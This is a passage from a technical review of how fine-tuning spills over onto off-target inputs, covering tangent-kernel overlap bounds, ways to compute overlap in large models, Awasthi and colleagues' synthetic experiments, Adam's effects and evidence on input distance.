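The same calculation covers polynomial regression, in which the model is a weighted sum of features such as x₁x₂ or x₁³. Such a model is nonlinear in its inputs but linear in its parameters, so the linear proof holds with the features in place of the inputs. The matrices Γ₁ and Γ₂ of average products between features replace the covariances, and the bound scales with Tr(Γ₁Γ₂) ÷ Tr(Γ₁)². Awasthi and colleagues also require each feature to average zero over the fine-tuning population, because otherwise the average could dominate the features and make their effective dimension very small.

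If the features are all products of two different coordinates, and the two populations are the same as before, there are N = d(d − 1)/2 features. Each has variance 1/d² in the fine-tuning population and c²/d² in the off-target population, so the ratio is c²/N. Quadrupling c now multiplies the bound by sixteen rather than four.

### The proof for nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model the Jacobians change during training, so the update can leave the original tangent space, and the outputs no longer follow the linearized model exactly. The proof shows that both errors are smaller than the effect the linear argument predicts.

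The argument begins with a lower bound on how far the parameters move. Telgarsky proves that under squared error, if the residual is small enough, the loss falls exponentially and the parameters stay near their starting point. For training in continuous time, his constants give the condition ‖r₀‖/α ≤ σ_min³/(24βσ_max), where β is a smoothness constant for J_S, and the parameters then move at most 6σ_max‖r₀‖/(ασ_min²). Awasthi and colleagues adapt this result to gradient descent. Because the parameters stay close to the start, the largest singular value of J_S never exceeds 2σ_max. The model must change its outputs by the full residual, so the parameters must move at least ‖r₀‖/(2ασ_max), half the minimum in the linear case.

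Next, the proof shows that nearly all of this movement lies in the original tangent space. The first gradient lies entirely inside it. A later gradient can leave it only to the extent that J_S has changed, which is at most β_S times the distance moved so far. Since the residuals shrink exponentially, the contributions from all steps add up to a finite total:

movement outside the tangent space ≤ constant × β_Sσ_max‖r₀‖² ÷ (α²σ_min⁴)

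This total scales with the square of the residual, so halving the residual halves the minimum movement but quarters the limit on the part outside. For a small enough residual, the part inside is at least ‖r₀‖/(4ασ_max).

The off-target outputs then respond as they would in a linear model. The part of the movement inside the tangent space changes the linearized outputs by a root-mean-square amount of at least γ times its length. The part outside could cancel some of this change, but at most Λ times its own length. The third limit on the residual keeps that cancellation below a fixed fraction of the whole.

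Because of curvature, the real off-target outputs can differ from the linearized ones, but by at most β‖Δ‖²/√3 in root mean square. This error also shrinks with the square of the residual, and the fourth limit keeps it smaller than the linear response. Subtracting it from the linear response gives the theorem's bound, with a constant smaller than ½.

The last two limits on the residual are proportional to γ, so a model with less overlap satisfies them only for smaller edits. A one-parameter example shows why some such limit is necessary. Suppose the output is θ at the fine-tuning input and 0.1θ − θ² at the off-target input, and θ starts at zero. The overlap is 0.1. Training the model to output 0.1 sets θ to 0.1, and the off-target output is again 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 because curvature cancels the linear response. If the target is 1 instead, the off-target output changes by −0.9, although the linear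 response alone would be +0.1.

These limits also cap the spillover the theorem can guarantee. The bound is proportional to γ² times the squared residual, and when the last two limits are binding, the largest permitted residual is proportional to γ. The largest guaranteed spillover is then proportional to γ⁴, so halving the overlap divides it by sixteen. In a linear model, β and β_S are zero and the restriction disappears.

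It is unclear how small the residual must be in a real network. Awasthi and colleagues say they work through a two-layer network as a third example, but their appendix contains only the linear and polynomial examples, which have no curvature to control. For a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, Telgarsky roughly estimates that σ_min and σ_max grow with the square root of the width, while the smoothness constant stays the same. If γ and Λ grow like the singular values, the permitted residual grows in proportion to the width and the bound does not change. These estimates are for random parameters, though, and a pre-trained model may behave differently.

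### Why low overlap does not guarantee low spillover

For a linear model trained by gradient descent, an upper bound follows from the same argument as the lower one:

½ · γ²‖Δ‖² ≤ spillover ≤ ½ · Γ²‖Δ‖²

where Γ² is the largest eigenvalue of K_off restricted to the tangent space. Both ends can be read from the NTK overlap matrix O of Doan and colleagues. With N off-target inputs, γ√N is the smallest singular value of Σ_off·O and Γ√N is the largest. Their published bound is somewhat looser, because it replaces Γ√N with the largest off-target strength times the largest cosine. The two papers thus describe opposite ends of one range. If γ is zero, spillover could be anything from zero up to the upper bound.

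Adding examples can widen this range. In the two-parameter model with three off-target inputs, we can add a second fine-tuning example, (0, 1) with target 0, which the model already outputs. The update is still (1, 0) and spillover is still 1.56. But the tangent space then includes directions with a much weaker off-target response, so γ² falls from 3.12 to 0.54 and the lower bound falls to 0.27, while the upper bound is 1.57. A new example can never raise γ, because the minimum is then taken over a larger space. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their result becomes weaker as the fine-tuning set grows.

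How quickly it weakens depends on how uneven the off-target response is across directions. In the Gaussian example with Σ₂ = cI/d, all directions have the same response, so γ² is c/d however many examples there are. Responses in real networks appear to be much less even. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, split the output change on an old task into perpendicular patterns, ordered by how strongly the old task's outputs respond to the parameters. In series of digit and photograph classification tasks, one to six patterns accounted for 50–90% of the squared change.

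They also study networks in which only the last layer trains. For each output, the features that feed this layer had only one to five dominant directions. A fine-tuning set with many more examples than that will probably include some combination of examples with almost no effect off target. That combination makes γ small, even if the edit moves the parameters in the directions with the strongest response. The smallest eigenvalue therefore predicts the size of spillover poorly when a few strong directions account for most of it.

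Spillover can be substantial even when the overlap is zero and the first training step leaves off-target outputs unchanged. Suppose the two-parameter model starts with both parameters at zero and is trained to output 1 at (2, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), and the only off-target input is (1, −1). The first gradient step moves the parameters along (1, 1), which does not affect the off-target output, so the overlap is zero. But gradient descent fits the first example faster than the second, so later steps turn away from that direction. Training ends at the parameters (0.5, 2), where the off-target output has changed by −1.5 and spillover is 1.125.

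Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version of this for language models. They consider the parameter directions that most affect a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and they suppose that the first fine-tuning gradient has a component of at most ε along those directions. Movement in these directions, weighted by its effect on the behaviour, is still at least

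(κ/2) · t² − ε · t − terms of order t³

after a short training time t. The coefficient κ measures how strongly the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions. If ε is negligible, the damage to the behaviour grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but it follows only if κ is large enough compared with ε. They found κ too expensive to compute for language models, so the theorem shows how a harmless-looking first step can lead to damage without showing how often it does.

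When the lazy regime holds, anyone who has the Jacobians and the residuals can use the kernel formula to calculate the off-target changes directly, as Hidekel and Raviv do. This gives a better prediction than the lower bound. The bound is more useful as an impossibility result, because it applies to every set of new labels with a given residual size. If γ is well above zero, gradient descent cannot make the edit without spillover for any choice of labels that meets the theorem's conditions.

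### Cross-entropy and long training

Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. When there is a single correct token, this loss approaches zero only as the raw scores behind the probabilities grow without limit. Training then has no finite end point, so the model cannot reach its targets as the theorem requires.

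*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) shows that this also undermines the constant-kernel assumption for fully connected and residual binary classifiers. If training continues indefinitely, the kernel at some pair of inputs departs from its infinite-width limit by at least λ₀/(2n²), where n is the number of training examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on them. Unlike under squared error, this gap does not shrink as the network gets wider. However, Yu and colleagues note that a wide network's kernel stays close to its limit early in training. A short fine-tuning run may therefore end before the gap matters.

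For a model that is linear in its parameters, the lower bound still holds for the raw scores. If fine-tuning changes the scores on its examples by a certain amount, the off-target scores must change by at least γ/σ_max times that amount, in root mean square. The probabilities may still barely change. With two tokens, raising the difference in scores by 2.3 moves a probability of 50% to 91%, but one of 99.99% only to 99.999%.

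Some forms of cross-entropy training do stay lazy. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wide network remains close to its linearized version throughout training if training penalizes parameter movement. Without a penalty, the same holds if the targets give every class some probability, as in label smoothing, which might replace a target of 100% with 90% and divide the rest among the other classes. In both cases, the gap between the network and its linearized version shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. This makes a cross-entropy version of the spillover theorem plausible, but the result applies to wide networks that start from random parameters, and the lower bound would still need a proof.

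Under squared error, if the theorem's conditions hold, the residuals shrink so fast that the total movement stays bounded however long training lasts. Outside those conditions, the guarantees weaken with time. Chizat and colleagues prove upper bounds on the gap between a model and its linearized version. Their bound for squared error grows with the square of the number of steps, and their bound for general losses grows exponentially with training time. The real gap may be much smaller than these bounds.

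*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* gives an upper bound on the distance between the starting and fine-tuned parameters. This bound grows in proportion to training time unless training penalizes parameter movement, in which case it levels off. The penalty also keeps the model closer to the lazy regime, where tangent-space overlap forces off-target outputs to change along with the edit.

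## How is overlap measured, and does it track spillover in linear and nonlinear models?

The definition of tangent-space overlap uses the population tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, this matrix would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store. But the overlap can be computed without building the matrix, because it depends only on inner products between gradients.

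### Computing overlap from inner products

For a model with one output, each input's Jacobian is a single gradient. Given m fine-tuning examples and N inputs sampled from the off-target distribution, let G_SS be the m × m matrix of inner products among the fine-tuning gradients, and let G_SB be the m × N matrix of inner products between the fine-tuning and off-target gradients. The entries of both matrices are tangent kernel values, and G_SS is the matrix K(S, S) from the earlier prediction formula.

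Any direction v in the fine-tuning tangent space is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning gradients. If u lists the weights, the squared length of v is uᵀG_SS u. The list G_SBᵀu gives the rate at which each off-target output changes along v, and the mean of the squared rates is uᵀ(G_SB G_SBᵀ/N)u. The squared overlap is therefore

γ² = smallest value of uᵀ(G_SB G_SBᵀ/N)u ÷ uᵀG_SS u, over all nonzero u

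This is a generalized eigenvalue problem of size m × m. With 32 fine-tuning examples, a laptop can solve it almost instantly once the inner products are computed.

One example is a linear model with three parameters, whose gradient at any input is the input itself. The fine-tuning points are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the off-target inputs are (1.73, 0, 0), (0, 0.173, 0) and (0, 0, 3.87) in equal shares. The population tangent kernel is then the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.01, 5). The fine-tuning points are perpendicular and have length 1, so G_SS is the identity matrix. G_SB has the rows (1.73, 0, 0) and (0, 0.173, 0), so G_SB G_SBᵀ/3 is diag(1, 0.01). The smallest ratio is 0.01, and the overlap is its square root, 0.1. The third off-target input has a zero inner product with both fine-tuning points, so the 5 in the kernel does not affect the overlap.

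If the off-target sample size N is smaller than m, some choice of weights gives every sampled output a rate of zero, so the estimated overlap is zero whatever the true value. Larger samples still tend to underestimate the overlap, because minimizing selects directions in which the outputs in that particular sample happen to respond weakly.

### The minimum and the average

In the example, suppose the label of the first fine-tuning point must rise by 1 while the second label stays fixed. The parameters move by (1, 0, 0), and spillover is ½ × 1 = 0.5. If the second label must rise by 1 instead, the parameters move by (0, 1, 0), and spillover is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. The two edits use the same inputs and the same size of residual, but the first causes a hundred times as much spillover. Tangent-space overlap is 0.1 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which labels change. The lower bound it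 gives, 0.005, is exact for the second edit but far below the spillover from the first.

An alternative to the minimum is the average off-target response over the tangent space, which here is (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.505. Half of this, about 0.25, is the expected spillover if the residuals form a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The average is therefore a reasonable guess when the labels are unknown, although it is wrong for both of the edits above. In general, it equals the trace of G_SS⁻¹ G_SB G_SBᵀ/N, divided by m, so calculating it requires the same two matrices as the minimum.

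The strongest response within the tangent space is 1, so spillover can be at most 0.5. The bound published by Doan and colleagues is looser, at 2.5.

Awasthi and colleagues compute the minimum and a broader statistic, the "projected-energy fraction". They give no formula for the fraction, but from its name it appears to be the share of the kernel's total strength that lies within the tangent space. In the example this is 1.01 ÷ 6.01, or 17%. They warn that the minimum can be very small even when the average is not, and that it varies more from one trial to the next.

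For a linear model with known residuals, the earlier kernel formula gives the spillover from the same two matrices:

spillover = ½ · rᵀG_SS⁻¹ (G_SB G_SBᵀ/N) G_SS⁻¹ r

where r lists the residuals. This prediction costs almost nothing extra, and it gives 0.5 and 0.005 for the two edits.

### Measuring overlap in a large model

One gradient of a model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the gradients for 32 fine-tuning examples and 1,000 off-target inputs would take about 14 terabytes, but G_SS and G_SB hold only 33,024 inner products. The challenge is to compute these without storing all the gradients.

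Researchers in training data attribution, who estimate how individual training examples affected a model, face the same problem. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a software library that can compute the inner products exactly without building the gradients. It uses the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For each token t of a text, let a_t be the layer's input and g_t the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is a sum of products of these vectors, one product per token. The inner product of the gradients for two texts is then

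Σ_t Σ_s (a_t · a′_s)(g_t · g′_s)

where t runs over the tokens of the first text, s runs over those of the second, and the primes mark the second text's vectors. Adding up the results for all layers gives the inner product for the whole model.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million entries, while the vectors for a 20-token text have only about 164,000. But the double sum compares every token of one text with every token of the other, so it needs much more computation when texts are long. According to the formulas of Liu and colleagues, comparing 32 texts with 1,000 others in such a layer takes about one-eighth as many operations as building the gradients if each text has 20 tokens, but about seven times as many if each has 512. The library estimates the computation each method needs and uses the one that needs less for each layer. It handled gradient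 comparisons for models of up to 110 billion parameters on four high-end graphics processors, although those runs also compressed the gradients.

Measuring overlap with an attribution tool would take two adjustments. First, the tool would have to compare gradients of the output, whereas attribution methods usually compare gradients of the loss. Under squared error, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the residual, so it nearly vanishes on examples that the model already gets right. Second, someone would have to choose a few outputs, such as the score of the correct token, and the overlap would describe only those. A language model has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens, the Jacobian at a single position in a text would have 100,000 rows, each with one entry per parameter.

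Random projection reduces memory use further. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a list of k numbers, where k is far smaller than the number of entries in the gradient. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that k has to grow only in proportion to log n ÷ ε² to keep all distances among n gradients within a fraction ε of their true values, however many parameters the model has. With k = 500, the 1,032 gradients would shrink to about half a million numbers in total.

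A dense random projection matrix for a seven-billion-parameter model and k = 500 would have 3.5 trillion entries. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) avoids storing such a matrix by generating each row from a random seed when needed. It reports average errors of 6–7% for k = 100 and about 3% for k = 500 in tests on updates to models with 124 and 163 million parameters. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps only some of the gradient's entries and then applies a random matrix that consists mostly of zeros.

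Errors of a few percent in distances may still be too large for measuring the smallest eigenvalue. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that preserving distances does not guarantee accuracy when a calculation also inverts a matrix. Without further adjustment, the projection needs at least as many rows as the rank of that matrix. Computing the overlap in effect inverts G_SS, so the number of rows, k, must be at least the number of fine-tuning outputs. This is easy with 32 examples, but a second problem remains.

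Projection adds a random error to every inner product, and because the overlap uses squared inner products, the errors do not cancel when averaged over the off-target inputs. They raise the estimated response in any direction by roughly the trace of the population tangent kernel divided by k. If a large model had the same inner products as the three-parameter example, this would be 6.01 ÷ 500, or about 0.012. The estimated squared overlap would then be roughly 0.02, twice its true value, and a true overlap of zero would be estimated as above zero. The average response, 0.505, would change by only about 2%. Random projection is therefore much better suited to measuring the average overlap than the minimum, which may require exact inner products.

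### The synthetic experiment

Awasthi and colleagues tested their theory on models small enough to avoid these problems. They created two artificial populations of inputs, A and B, fine-tuned each model on examples from A, and measured spillover on B.

Each input is a sequence of five tokens, and each token is a list of 80 numbers. In the main experiment, populations A and B each have a random six-dimensional subspace of the 80-dimensional space. A token is a random combination of its population's six directions plus a little noise in all 80 dimensions. The two subspaces share 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their directions, rounded to a whole number of directions. At 100%, A and B are the same population.

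The experiment uses three kinds of model:

- a linear model, which receives the five tokens as one list of 400 numbers;
- a two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons, which receives the same list;
- an attention+MLP model, which passes the tokens through one self-attention layer and then a small network with 48 hidden neurons. Self-attention, the central component of most language models, lets a model combine information from different tokens.

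A separate random network, the teacher, generates the original labels. For the attention+MLP model the teacher has the same architecture as the model itself, and for the other two it is a two-layer ReLU network. Each model first trains for 80 steps on 5,000 labelled examples, half from A and half from B. It then trains for 50 steps on between 8 and 100 examples from A with edited labels. The edit adds

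4 · tanh(2 × the average of the five tokens' first coordinates)

to the teacher's label. The tanh function is close to a straight line for small values, so the edit is nearly linear in the input. Both training phases use the Adam optimizer. Awasthi and colleagues measured spillover on 1,000 fresh inputs from B and averaged each result over 40 random trials. They report mean squared changes without the factor of ½, and the figures below follow them.

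With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover rose steeply with the number of shared directions.

| Model | No shared directions | All six shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 | about 60-fold |
| Attention+MLP | 0.0062 | 0.1493 | about 24-fold |

The two-layer network showed a similar trend, although the paper gives no figures for it. Spillover also increased with computed overlap in all three models at 8 and 16 fine-tuning examples, and in the two nonlinear models at 50 and 75. With no shared directions, spillover stayed near zero at every fine-tuning set size. The pattern also held in the attention+MLP model with a penalty on parameter movement.

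As a control, Awasthi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on edited examples from both populations, to check whether errors on B were large only because the edited task was hard to learn there. They describe the attention+MLP model's error on both populations as quite small, but again give no figure. This control matters less for spillover than for the error on B, because spillover does not depend on the labels on B.

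A more informative control would fine-tune on the same examples from A with their original labels. After eighty steps of pretraining, the model may still differ from the teacher, and the linear model cannot match a ReLU teacher exactly however long it trains. Fine-tuning therefore corrects old errors on A as well as teaching the edit, and some of those corrections could also change the outputs on B. The control would show how much of the measured spillover comes from these corrections.

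### How much the results show

The results are good evidence that spillover depends on whether the two populations vary in the same directions, because the effect is large and appears in three architectures and at several fine-tuning set sizes. They are weaker evidence that the smallest eigenvalue predicts the size of the spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues write that the computed overlap "predicts the spillover", but they report neither a correlation nor a prediction error on held-out settings. Overlap and spillover both rise across the same five settings, and any other quantity that rises with the number of shared directions would appear to predict spillover too. The random draws differ even within one setting, so a harder test would be to check whether the trials with more overlap, among the 40 run, also have more spillover. Awasthi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

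Across population A, the average of the tokens' first coordinates has a variance of about 1/400, so the edit has a mean square of about 0.156. When all six directions are shared, the spillover in both models is almost equal to this value. A and B are then the same population, so the simplest explanation is ordinary generalization, in which the models learned the edit and applied it to new inputs of the same kind. Few people would call B off-target in this case, because the fine-tuning examples come from it.

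If the linear model learned the edit exactly and changed nothing else, its spillover would average about 0.026 per shared direction over random subspaces. That gives 0 for no shared directions and 0.156 for six, compared with reported values of 0.0026 and 0.1555. Average overlap also rises roughly in proportion to the number of shared directions, so it should track spillover well between these two settings too.

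The smallest eigenvalue should behave very differently. The linear model's gradient is its input, a list of 400 numbers. Inputs from B vary strongly in only 5 × 6 = 30 directions, six for each token. If the noise in each coordinate has variance τ², the population tangent kernel has 30 eigenvalues equal to 1/6 + τ² and 370 equal to τ².

With 32 fine-tuning examples, the tangent space has 32 dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix restricted to a 32-dimensional subspace lies between the full matrix's smallest eigenvalue and its 32nd largest (Cauchy's interlacing theorem). Both are τ² here, so the squared overlap is exactly τ², whether the populations share no directions or all six.

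This happens because a 32-dimensional space cannot fit inside a 30-dimensional one. The tangent space must contain at least two directions in which off-target inputs vary only through noise, and these directions determine the minimum. (An intercept in the linear model would add one more strong direction, for a total of only 31.) The lower bound still holds, but it is little help in estimating the size of spillover. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the bound with the ½ included would be about 0.0003 when all six directions are shared. Actual spillover on the same scale is about 0.078, roughly 260 times as large.

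This seems to conflict with the paper's measurements, in which the computed overlap of the linear model rises with the number of shared directions at 32 examples. Sampling error could account for some of the rise. If the kernel comes from 1,000 off-target inputs, a rough calculation puts the estimated minimum at about 0.67τ² with no shared directions and 0.89τ² with six, because the second minimum is taken over fewer noise directions. A smaller sample would exaggerate the difference. The paper doesn't state the noise level or how many off-target inputs were used to compute the overlap, so the cause of the rise remains unclear.

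Smaller fine-tuning sets test the smallest eigenvalue more fairly. Each shared direction contributes five dimensions, one per token. With eight examples, two shared directions provide ten strong dimensions, enough for every direction in the tangent space to have an off-target effect well beyond noise. With 16 examples, this takes four shared directions. The results for eight examples are therefore the most relevant to the linear model, and Awasthi and colleagues find that spillover rises with overlap there. But their simplified formula for Gaussian inputs may not apply, because eight is not a small fraction of the effective dimension, which is at most about 30.

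The interlacing argument does not apply directly to the nonlinear models. The two-layer network has about 51,000 parameters, and its gradients on B may vary strongly in many more than 30 directions, so the minimum could be larger even with 32 examples. Sharing more input directions probably also makes the two populations' gradients more alike, so the experiment cannot show whether gradients predict spillover better than the inputs alone. In the linear model, the gradients and inputs are identical. A sharper test would use populations whose inputs share many directions while their gradients share few, or the reverse. A second set of experiments, in which the off-target inputs grow longer, separates overlap from distance but not from every other property of the inputs.

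### The effect of using Adam

The experiments used Adam, whose updates can leave the tangent space, and this can make the lower bound false even in a linear model. Suppose a model with two parameters, both starting at zero, is learning to output 1 at (1, 0.5), and the only off-target input is (1, −1). Gradient descent moves the parameters along (1, 0.5) and ends at (0.8, 0.4). The off-target output changes by 0.4, so spillover is 0.08, which equals the lower bound. Adam moves both parameters equally and ends at (0.67, 0.67). The off-target output is 0.67 − 0.67 = 0, so spillover is zero, below the bound. For a different off-target input, (0, 1), Adam causes more change than gradient descent, 0.67 compared with 0.4.

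In *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with Adam-like methods in linear models with more parameters than examples. The difference was modest in their example with 50 parameters, where Adagrad, a relative of Adam, had 6% lower test error than gradient descent with ten training examples and 5% higher test error with 40. Shah, Basu and colleagues also prove that a squared penalty on the parameters gives the problem a single solution, which both kinds of method reach. In a linear model, a penalty on movement from the starting point should work the same way and bring Adam's final update back into the tangent space, if training runs long enough.

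A substantial part of Adam's first step in the synthetic experiment probably lies outside the tangent space, because the step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry. If the 400 entries are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the step's squared length is outside the tangent space, by a rough calculation. This could explain some of the spillover that remains when the populations share no directions, though noise and corrections of old errors could also contribute.

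Gradient comparisons for language models suggest that the choice of optimizer can matter a lot. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated how leaving one example out of a training step would change the loss on test examples, then repeated the training to check. The models were trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried for each model.

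| Model | Learning rate | Estimate assumes gradient descent | Estimate accounts for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

Accounting for the optimizer improved the correlation by at least 75% in each case. These are estimates of an example's effect on loss over the rest of training, not of spillover, so the figures do not apply directly here. But they suggest that a measure built for gradient descent could rank effects poorly in a model trained with AdamW.

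Replacing the tangent kernel with one suited to Adam would fix part of the problem. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) show that early in training, an Adam step on one example changes the output at another input in proportion to the inner product of that input's gradient and the signs of the training example's gradient. In the two-parameter example, the signs of (1, 0.5) are (1, 1). Their inner product with (1, −1) is zero, which correctly predicts no off-target change.

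This kernel does not directly give a new version of tangent-space overlap. With several fine-tuning examples, Adam's first step depends on the signs of a weighted sum of gradients, which generally differ from a weighted sum of the gradients' signs. The possible steps therefore do not form a subspace on which to compute a smallest eigenvalue. Later steps also depend on earlier gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

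## Does distance between inputs predict off-target change?

Input distance takes the least computation of the four candidates, but experimental results are mixed on whether it predicts off-target change. As inputs get farther from the training examples, their outputs change less in some experiments and more in others.

### The evidence for distance

The best-known evidence in favour comes from He and Su's work on local elasticity, the tendency of a training step to have less effect on dissimilar inputs. After a step on an input x, they measure the effect on another input x′ by

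relative change = |change in output at x′| ÷ |change in output at x|

For a small step this is |K(x, x′)| ÷ K(x, x), where K is the tangent kernel.

In their 2019 experiments, He and Su trained networks to separate two classes of points in three dimensions. In one dataset, each class lies on a wavy closed curve, and in the other, on the sides of a box. For pairs of points from the same class, He and Su compared relative change with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between them along the curve or surface. The table gives the correlations.

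| Dataset | ReLU network | Linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Closed curve | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Box | −0.92 | −0.14 |

Distance was therefore an excellent predictor in the ReLU networks and a poor one in linear networks of the same size.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the absolute values in the measure. In a linear model without an intercept, with inputs spread evenly around a circle, a step at one point has no effect a quarter of the way round and an equal and opposite effect at the far side, as in the earlier two-parameter example. Distance along the circle has a correlation of −0.99 with the signed change but zero with the absolute change. In a ReLU network with random weights, the change at the far side is zero, and the correlation with the absolute change is about −0.85. On the circle, the nonlinearity therefore makes distance more predictive mainly by preventing change on the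 opposite side of the origin. Absolute change is still the right quantity for predicting spillover, because spillover includes changes in both directions.

Real images have no known surface along which to measure a path, so tests on them usually compare categories. He and Su took a trained image classifier and made one training step on a picture of a tabby cat. Its predictions for a picture of a tiger cat changed by a KL divergence of 0.03, compared with 0.002 for a warplane. Yet the warplane was closer to the tabby in pixel values, at a Euclidean distance of 511, compared with 854 for the tiger cat. With 50 tabby cats, the predictions for tiger cats again changed significantly more than those for warplanes. However, the reported average relative changes, 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, seem to show the opposite, and the paper does not explain why. The single-picture result supports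 local elasticity but counts against pixel distance as the measure of similarity.

*Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (Deng, He and Su, 2020) estimates how much removing one training photograph would change a classifier's loss on a test photograph. Removing a photograph of a plane affected the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats. The effect did not depend on class in a linear model, but it did in a model with random features. Deng, He and Su add that this pattern, called local elasticity, is absent in untrained networks and becomes pronounced only after several passes through the data. The pixels don't change during training, so pixel distance cannot explain why the pattern appears.

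How a training step on one input changes the output for another can depend on the labels as well as the distance between the inputs. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (Chen, He and Su, 2020) gives the example of photographs that each show a cat or a dog together with a chair or a bench. Suppose one photograph shows a dog and a chair, and another shows a dog and a bench. A training step on one should push the output for the other in the same direction if the model tells dogs from cats, but in the opposite direction if it tells chairs from benches. The distance between the photographs is the same in both cases, so no measure of distance alone can be right for both models. The tangent kernel can differ between the two trained models, because it is computed from parameters shaped by the labels used in earlier training.

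Later tests gave mixed results. The original measure applies to models with one output. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) extends it to several outputs by comparing the lengths of the two lists of output changes. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested extensions of this kind on image classifiers. These extensions did not clearly distinguish same-class pairs from different-class pairs, but a version that uses KL divergence did. By that measure, the effect of a step on other classes shrank during training, while the effect within a class stayed fairly constant.

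Dan and colleagues also trained a network to predict a number from 50 random input coordinates. Relative change tended to fall with Euclidean distance at each of the six points in training they checked. But it rose quickly early in training and then stayed high, so the effect of a training step on one input carried over more to other inputs in the trained network than in the untrained one. The later phase is the relevant one for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model.

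Some of the downward trend in that experiment may come from the lengths of the inputs. Dan and colleagues held the affected input fixed and varied the training input. A longer training input is farther away on average and has a larger kernel value with itself, which lowers the relative change. In the earlier two-parameter linear model, for example, a step at (3, 0) changes the output at (1, 0) by a third as much as the output at (3, 0), while a step at (1, 0) changes the output at (3, 0) by three times as much as the output at (1, 0).

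### The evidence against distance

Awasthi and colleagues tested the effect of distance directly in their covariance-scale experiment. It uses the same models, edit and training procedure as their subspace experiment, but different populations. Fine-tuning inputs come from population A, in which every coordinate has mean zero and variance 1/80. Off-target inputs come from population B, which has the same mean but variance c/80. At c = 1 the populations are identical, and as c grows, B spreads out around A. The largest c is 80 in the main text and 64 in the appendix, which describes the released code.

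The expected squared distance between a token from A and one from B is c + 1, so raising c from 1 to 80 multiplies the typical distance by about 6.4, or by about 5.7 if the largest value was 64. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover rose with distance in both the linear model and the attention+MLP model. Awasthi and colleagues plot this rise but don't give the numbers.

In a linear model, as in the earlier Gaussian example, spillover is proportional to c for any given parameter update. The same is true of a ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input doubles the value of every neuron, both before and after fine-tuning. In the experiment, the update may also vary with c, because half of the pretraining data came from B.

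### Direction and scale

The results for and against distance fit together once distance is split into its parts. For any two inputs,

‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2‖x‖‖x′‖ cos(angle)

In a linear model, a gradient step on a training input x changes the output at an off-target input x′ in proportion to ‖x‖‖x′‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Widening the angle towards 90 degrees increases the distance between the inputs and reduces the change. Lengthening x′ when it is already longer than x also increases the distance, but makes the change larger. So the output at a more distant input can change less or more, depending on whether the extra distance comes from angle or length.

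Points on He and Su's closed curve differ almost only in direction. According to the curve's formula, they all lie between 7 and 9 units from the origin. (Points on the box lie between about 8 and 13 units away.) The covariance-scale experiment varies only scale, because the angles between inputs from A and B have the same distribution at every c. This difference between the experiments probably explains most of the disagreement.

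The choice between geodesic and Euclidean distance matters less here because the curve is so close to a circle that points farther apart along it are nearly always farther apart in a straight line too. The choice would matter on a curve that folds back on itself, where two points can almost touch even though the path between them is long.

He and Su's use of relative change doesn't explain the disagreement either. For a given training input, they divide every off-target change by the same number, so the order of the changes stays the same. Dividing by the size of the off-target outputs instead would remove the rise with c in the linear model, because those outputs grow with c at the same rate as the changes.

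Length causes the same difficulty when the distance is between gradients instead of inputs. He and Su point out that the squared distance between two gradients is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′), so it tracks the kernel only if all gradients have about the same length. They suggest that normalising the data helps, and one of their experiments supports this. In it, they sorted unlabelled pictures of two digits into two groups, using the output changes after training steps. With the kernel-based measure, normalising the data improved accuracy on all six pairs of digits, for example from 51.4% to 71.0% for fives and eights. Sorting by pixel distance reached only 50.4% on that pair, though He and Su had chosen the pairs on which it does worst.

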